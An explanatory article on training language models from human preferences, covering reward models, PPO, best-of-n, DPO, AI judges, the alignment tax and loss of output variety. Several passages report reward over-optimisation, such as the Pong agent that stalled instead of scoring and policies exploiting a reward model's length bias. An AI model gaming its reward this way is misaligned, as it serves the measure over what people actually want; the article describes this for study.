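Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number for how well the system is doing. A video game's score can serve as one, but it is hard to write such a rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead learned the reward function from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one or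 marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to get a high predicted reward. The network and the agent were both trained while people were still comparing clips, so people kept judging the agent's recent behaviour.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, which were harder, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons improved a good deal on most and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but never got past the first level of Qbert. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In the best-known experiment, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took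 less than an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, and a person could hardly have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints.

The method worked much worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the agent's early behaviour, and nobody had judged what the agent did later.

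Another problem is that the agent behaves randomly early in training, and if all the clips look equally bad, people can't convey much by choosing between them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this by training the agent to imitate human demonstrations first and then improving it with preferences. Language model developers later settled on the same order.

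Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used the method to train language models to summarise text and continue it in a given style. Their summarisation model mostly copied sentences from the source, which their labelers liked, but the labelers often disagreed with the researchers about quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put much more work into the labels, giving labelers detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking agreement throughout. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

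Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. After training on them, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. The team couldn't afford to spend the same amount on high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations that take labelers the same time to produce.

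### Collecting comparisons

Comparing two summaries usually takes less time and skill than writing a better one. Comparisons also provide information that demonstrations don't. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, a model that imitates text gets no indication that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym, whereas a labeler who compares two outputs can reject the one with the invented fact. And because the outputs come from the model, the labels concern mistakes that it makes.

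Labelers could instead score each output, but Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare outputs consistently much more easily than they could give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons also worked much better as training data on their robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither type of label was consistently better.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of $K$ outputs gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. About 80% of the prompts came from customers, and most of the outputs came from the supervised models. The contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but did the reverse in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard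 from the one OpenAI used to judge the final models.

These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the dataset usually doesn't show whether a choice was obvious or disputed.

Developers also have to decide which outputs to compare. To find informative comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes several newer methods for choosing pairs as training proceeds, but notes that in practice developers often choose all the pairs in advance and have them labeled in one batch. This is easier to organize, but it brings back the risk from the Pong experiment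 that the model will start producing outputs unlike those people judged.

### Training the reward model

Developers train the reward model on the comparisons so that it can score any output. They usually start from the instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that outputs a single number. To relate these numbers to people's choices, most use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952.

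Suppose each output has a positive strength, and the chance that a labeler prefers it to another output is its share of their combined strength. An output with strength 3 would then beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Let an output's strength be $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. If two outputs for the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

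$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives the second. The second is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the rewards, so only that difference affects the prediction. If the rewards are equal, the predicted preference is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

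Training looks for the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging it over the dataset gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

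$\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the output the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other output. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the score gap is nearly three times as large.

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change this loss, so developers have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another needn't mean the first response is better.

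The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all preferences fit on one scale and treats disagreement as noise. If 73% of labelers always prefer A and the other 27% always prefer B, it learns the same reward gap as if every labeler chose A with 73% probability. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of choosing either option never exceeds 95%, however large the reward gap.

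Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons together and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model trained on it eight times per pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, so that the model scored each of the nine outputs once and the loss used those scores for all 36 comparisons. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger reward models could be unstable to train and took much more compute to use.

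#### How accurate reward models are

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. So most of what the models learned carried over to other people, at least those hired and instructed in the same way.

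The reward model's accuracy of 70% is better than it looks, because labelers agree with each other only 72.6% of the time. The highest accuracy a model could reach depends on how their disagreement is spread across comparisons, not just on the agreement rate. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every comparison, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If instead they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would also agree about 73% of the time, but no model could predict more than about 73% of their choices. The reward model could therefore be close to the limit or more than ten points below it, and one label per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

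Reward model accuracy improves slowly with scale. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%.

They also tested what the reward model had learned. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for other human judges. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans. The model had learned a good deal about meaning, but it had also learned a bias towards longer summaries, which a policy can exploit.

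### Optimising against the reward model

In the third step, the reward model scores new outputs and the policy learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers can't do this by simply following the gradient of the reward back through the output, because the policy picks discrete tokens at random. They use reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT and the summarisation models used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One round goes as follows:

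1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward the response will get in the end. If the estimate was 0.4 before a token and 1.1 after it, the token gets credit for 0.7. This credit is called the advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within limits.

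PPO uses these limits because it makes several updates with the same batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio so that a single batch can't change the policy too much. With InstructGPT's clipping value of 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further.

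Ouyang and colleagues generated 256,000 responses, roughly eight per prompt. They split each batch of 512 responses into eight smaller batches and updated the model on each, for about 4,000 updates in total. No human judged these responses during training. The reward model is useful largely because it lets developers extend a fixed set of human judgements to as many new outputs as they want.

This procedure uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the value function and a frozen copy of the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

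#### The objective and its KL penalty

The frozen copy is there for the KL penalty. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model trained. Outside that range, the policy can find outputs that score well and that people dislike, a failure called reward over-optimisation.

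Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term to protect abilities from pre-training:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\pi_\theta) = J(\pi_\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pre-training data}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The extra term is the pre-training objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary documents. They added it because scores on some public benchmarks had dropped during RLHF. Strengthening the KL penalty instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pre-training examples for every response in the reinforcement learning run.

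#### The best possible policy

Without the pre-training term, the objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and, for the best policy, try the formula

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

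$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Then put this reward into the objective for any policy $\pi$. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) rearranges the objective in the same way. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

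For example, suppose a model has three possible outputs with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| Policy | Output with reward 0 | Output with reward 1 | Output with reward 2 | Average reward | KL from reference |
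|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At $\beta = 1$, the output with the highest reward still isn't the most likely one, because the reference model rarely produces it. A policy that always gave that output would have a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. This is lower than the 0.50 from leaving the model unchanged.

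Two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative probability, and an output that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. So at its optimum, RLHF only reweights outputs that the reference model can already produce. But the exponential makes that reweighting very strong when $\beta$ is small. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward output by exp(5), or about 150. A run of 4,000 updates probably stopped well short of that optimum. If so, both the KL penalty and the length of the run limited how far the policy drifted from the reference model.

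Nobody can sample directly from $\pi^*$ for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. Developers can also approximate $\pi^*$ without any training, or skip the reward model.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. It generates $n$ outputs, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In the example above, drawing four outputs from the reference model and keeping the best gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.52. With $\beta = 0.75$, the optimal formula gives a slightly higher average reward of 1.26 at nearly the same divergence, 0.53.

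The usual estimate for the KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 for four samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that later work showed this to be an upper bound. Earlier experiments with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning found that reward grew with the square root of the divergence. Doubling the gain in reward would then take four times the divergence, which by the usual estimate means going from 4 samples to more than 30.

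Best-of-n is easy to implement and lets researchers test a reward model without also testing the training algorithm. However, each reply takes $n$ times as much computation to generate for as long as the model is in use. Some developers therefore train the policy to imitate the best-of-n outputs, which moves the extra computation into training.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the best policy in reverse. Any reward has a best policy, so any policy can also stand for a reward, namely the one for which it would be the best policy. The equation for $r(x,y)$ above gives that reward, except for the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in this difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\rho_w$ be the policy's probability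 for the preferred output divided by the reference model's probability for it, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the other output. Replacing the rewards in the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)\right]$$

This holds in the worked example. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best output's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.66 and the second's fell from 0.3 to 0.27. Multiplying the logarithm of each output's new-to-old probability ratio by $\beta$ gives 0.94 and −0.06, which differ by 1, the original reward gap.

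DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, generates no outputs during training and works much like supervised fine-tuning. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate into meaningless text.

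The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred output becomes less likely. Suppose both outputs start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the other to 0.01. At $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the model now gives the preferred output half as often. The lost probability has gone to outputs outside the comparison. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Polish language model with DPO-Positive, a variant that addresses this problem by adding a penalty when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

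*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred outputs, and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. In this respect DPO resembles instruction tuning, where the model also learns from good examples.

### Comparing PPO, DPO and best-of-n

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On dialogue, DPO did about as well as best-of-n with 128 samples.

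These results may reflect the difficulty of running PPO more than its limits. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward for the same KL divergence even when PPO used that true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have failed to optimise it. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no post-training, and they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

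RLHF and DPO are also mathematically equivalent only under conditions that don't hold in practice. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the right answer. They also construct a case where only a few features of the output affect the reward, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn that reward.

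A more practical difference is where the outputs come from. Zhao and colleagues classify RLHF as on-policy learning, because the model trains on outputs it has just generated, and standard DPO as off-policy, because it trains on a fixed set. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated this difference from the choice of loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts and scored its responses with an existing reward model. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. They varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the responses. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each response against others to the same prompt. A GPT-4 model then compared the trained models' answers with those of a fixed baseline, with a correction for length.

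| Training | Responses come from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | the starting model | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | a copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | a copy updated every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | the current model | 83.1% |
| GRPO | the current model | 75.2% |

Offline DPO improved the model less than half as much as online DPO, but generating the training outputs with a copy of the model up to ten steps out of date worked almost as well as using the current model. The same pattern appeared on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Offline DPO raised accuracy on one test from 47.4% to 53.7%, while the other methods all reached 57.2% to 58.9%. Fresh outputs therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, which fits what Christiano and colleagues saw on Pong in 2017. But online DPO loses much of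 the simplicity that made DPO attractive, because it needs a reward model or another judge to label new outputs throughout training.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* compares it with DPO and reports that PPO with a purpose-built Polish reward model brought no improvement. This is a single project, and its result depends on the quality of its reward model. On this evidence, offline DPO is a reasonable choice for a team with a fixed dataset and little computing power. A team that can generate and score new outputs should probably do so, but neither experiment gives it a strong reason to choose PPO.

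### Feedback from AI judges

A language model can also judge new outputs, an approach known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Bai and colleagues used it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where people wrote the rubric and a language model applied it to produce the comparisons. AI judges are cheap and fast, but their choices depend on how developers word the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on pairs of DPO and PPO summaries. GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did and chose DPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the 58% from human judges.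 The added wording changed which method won, even though GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs about as often with either prompt. A policy trained on the choices of a judge that favours longer summaries would learn to write them.

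## What preference training changes in a language model

People usually prefer a preference-trained model's answers to those of the model it started from. However, the training makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and it can lower scores on tests that labelers never see. Some of these effects appear in many models, but the evidence for others comes from a single model family.

### InstructGPT's results

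Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI API customers who had supplied none of the training data, and had their own contractors judge the outputs. Most of the test prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it. However, neither group had written the prompts, so both had to guess what each customer wanted.

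GPT-3 alone received the lowest ratings. Adding a few worked examples before the request (few-shot prompting) raised them, fine-tuning on demonstrations raised them more, and RLHF produced the highest ratings. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time. They preferred it to the supervised model about 73% of the time. Because both of those models had learned from demonstrations, this last comparison gives the best estimate of what RLHF added.

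Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the smaller model was not more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a description, it scored 55.9% with worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3 scored 79.1%. But most customers wanted a piece of writing or a list of ideas, so a small model that attempted the task was more useful to them than a large one that responded with another prompt.

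InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks like summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input (21% of the time, compared with 41%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25.1% of the time, the supervised model 27.1% and InstructGPT 68.9%, according to models that OpenAI had trained to grade the answers. Nearly all of that gain came from RLHF. However, the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

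The results on toxic language depended on the instruction. When the prompt asked for a respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the difference disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT had a higher average toxicity score than GPT-3 (0.400 versus 0.285). RLHF had made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, even when it asked for offensive language. RLHF did not significantly improve results on two tests of social bias, which measure how evenly a model divides its probability between paired sentences, such as one with "he" and one with "she".

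### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of performance on other tasks that comes with this training. They measured it on public benchmarks at each stage. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
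| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF alone lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The last column shows the released InstructGPT, which was trained with the extra pre-training term described above. Adding this term recovered all of the lost points on SQuADv2 and most of them on DROP and translation, and labelers liked the outputs about as much as before.

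The alignment tax did not affect every task, and RLHF was not always the cause. RLHF raised the score on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, from 61.4% to 71.1%. On HellaSwag, supervised tuning caused the decline. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after supervised tuning and to 13.1 after RLHF, and the pre-training updates raised it only to 15.2.

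Part of the tax may come from a change in how the model words its answers. The reading and translation scores count the words an answer shares with a reference, so a model that has learned to write full, friendly sentences loses points even when it is right. Wording can't explain the lower HellaSwag score, because there the researchers determine the model's choice from the probabilities it gives to fixed endings.

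On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't repair the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. When the team trained the same model for twice as long with the pre-training updates, its scores on both benchmarks started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below, so how well the updates work depends on when training stops. All of these figures come from GPT-3 models, and the losses in a current pipeline could be quite different in size.

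### Generalisation to new kinds of request

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues give only a few examples, and these abilities might come from the supervised stage.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the two stages. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. For general instructions, they used existing AlpacaFarm models built on the same base model. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

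RLHF beat supervised tuning on every test set, familiar or not. Kirk and colleagues also measured how much each method's win rate dropped on unfamiliar inputs, because a higher win rate alone doesn't show better generalisation. The drop was similar for all three methods when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles. It was also similar when the inputs changed from AlpacaFarm's own instructions to a mix of public ones. RLHF had a much smaller drop only on the hardest test, in which each instruction contained several steps that built on one another.

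Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs get further from the training data. This would help explain why RLHF works well in chat products, where people make many kinds of requests. But the evidence comes from only one test set and one base model.

The supervised models might also have generalised better with better data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) compares supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks, and concludes that supervised models seem to memorise largely because developers train them on fixed prompts. Supervised models trained on varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports a similar result for a carefully mixed dataset, when both methods were allowed the same number of sampled outputs. Both results make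 it harder to attribute RLHF's advantage to the method itself, although neither study was about human preferences.

### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also had each summarisation model write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences and used a separate network to measure how much the summaries differed in meaning. On both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the supervised model's.

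Even RLHF's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but did not have this problem, so the reward model alone can't be the cause. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, but their measures suit short outputs and might have missed a difference.

Later work shows that preference training is not always the stage that removes most of the variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each training stage, on 15 tasks. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and a third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's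 variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in supervised training, which used the outputs of only two other models, so DPO had little left to remove. The supervised data for the Instruct version came from more sources and left more variety, and DPO removed a large part of it. How much variety preference training removes therefore depends on the supervised stage before it.

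Other studies also find that preference training reduces variety, but their results for supervised tuning differ. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all of the aligned models' sampled answers meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the human text they should match, and that supervised tuning can correct either too little or too much variety. The loss of variety under preference training has thus been replicated, but the stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3 come from only one model family.

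Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. To measure that share, the Olmo 3 researchers compared only the correct outputs on tasks with checkable answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Correct answers therefore became more alike too.

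Fiction has no errors to remove in this sense. A language model judged the final Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the variety of meaning fell by 63%. The Think model told much the same story in different words. Its variety of word choice rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

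Models from different companies also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, individual models repeated themselves, and different companies' models converged on the same ideas, sometimes in identical phrases. Preference training may contribute to this, as may similar pre-training text or training on each other's outputs.

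*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one familiar cliché, a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

### Typical answers and the optimal policy

The formula for the best RLHF policy explains part of the loss. As shown above, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If labelers judged purely on quality, a set of equally good jokes would stay as varied as before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers don't judge this way, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. In their model, the learned reward is the output's real quality, $q(x,y)$, plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, plus some noise that depends only on the prompt. A larger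 $\alpha$ means a stronger preference for text that the base model finds likely. The noise cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. In the formula for the best policy, the preference for likely text contributes an extra factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power of $\alpha/\beta$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

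Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, the exponent is 6 and the first joke's probability rises to about 0.95. A mild preference for familiar text can thus give one of several equally good jokes nearly all the probability.

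Zhang and colleagues tested for this taste on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models.

This is good evidence that labelers prefer predictable text, but some of that preference may not be bias, since the more predictable of two equally correct responses may also be clearer. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers fitted them to the likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Helpfulness ratings are also on a different scale from a reward model's scores.

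The theory also leaves some results unexplained. A larger $\beta$ should bring the exponent closer to 1 and restore variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both variety and performance fell further. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its variety in supervised tuning, which uses no reward. The sharpening of the optimal policy plausibly causes much of the variety loss in DPO and RLHF, but it can't account for the whole loss.

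Much of the base model's variety is still available with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas, but when asked for a distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, when averaged, were close to the states' frequencies in a pre-training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

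The Olmo 3 researchers, by contrast, conclude that developers can't restore the lost variety when running the model. They tried switching off the Think model's reasoning, which lowered accuracy and restored no variety, but this doesn't rule out that a better prompt could.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Pre-training encourages this, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next. A reward for pleasing labelers does not provide this incentive. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that pre-trained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this calibration as their probabilities shift towards the more likely answers.

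Sharpening the policy could cause this. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these probabilities match how often such answers are correct. Squaring and rescaling them gives 0.84 and 0.16. The first answer is still the more likely one and is still correct 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident. Doubling the temperature would exactly undo this change, but real preference training sharpens some answers more than others, so no single temperature would correct them all.

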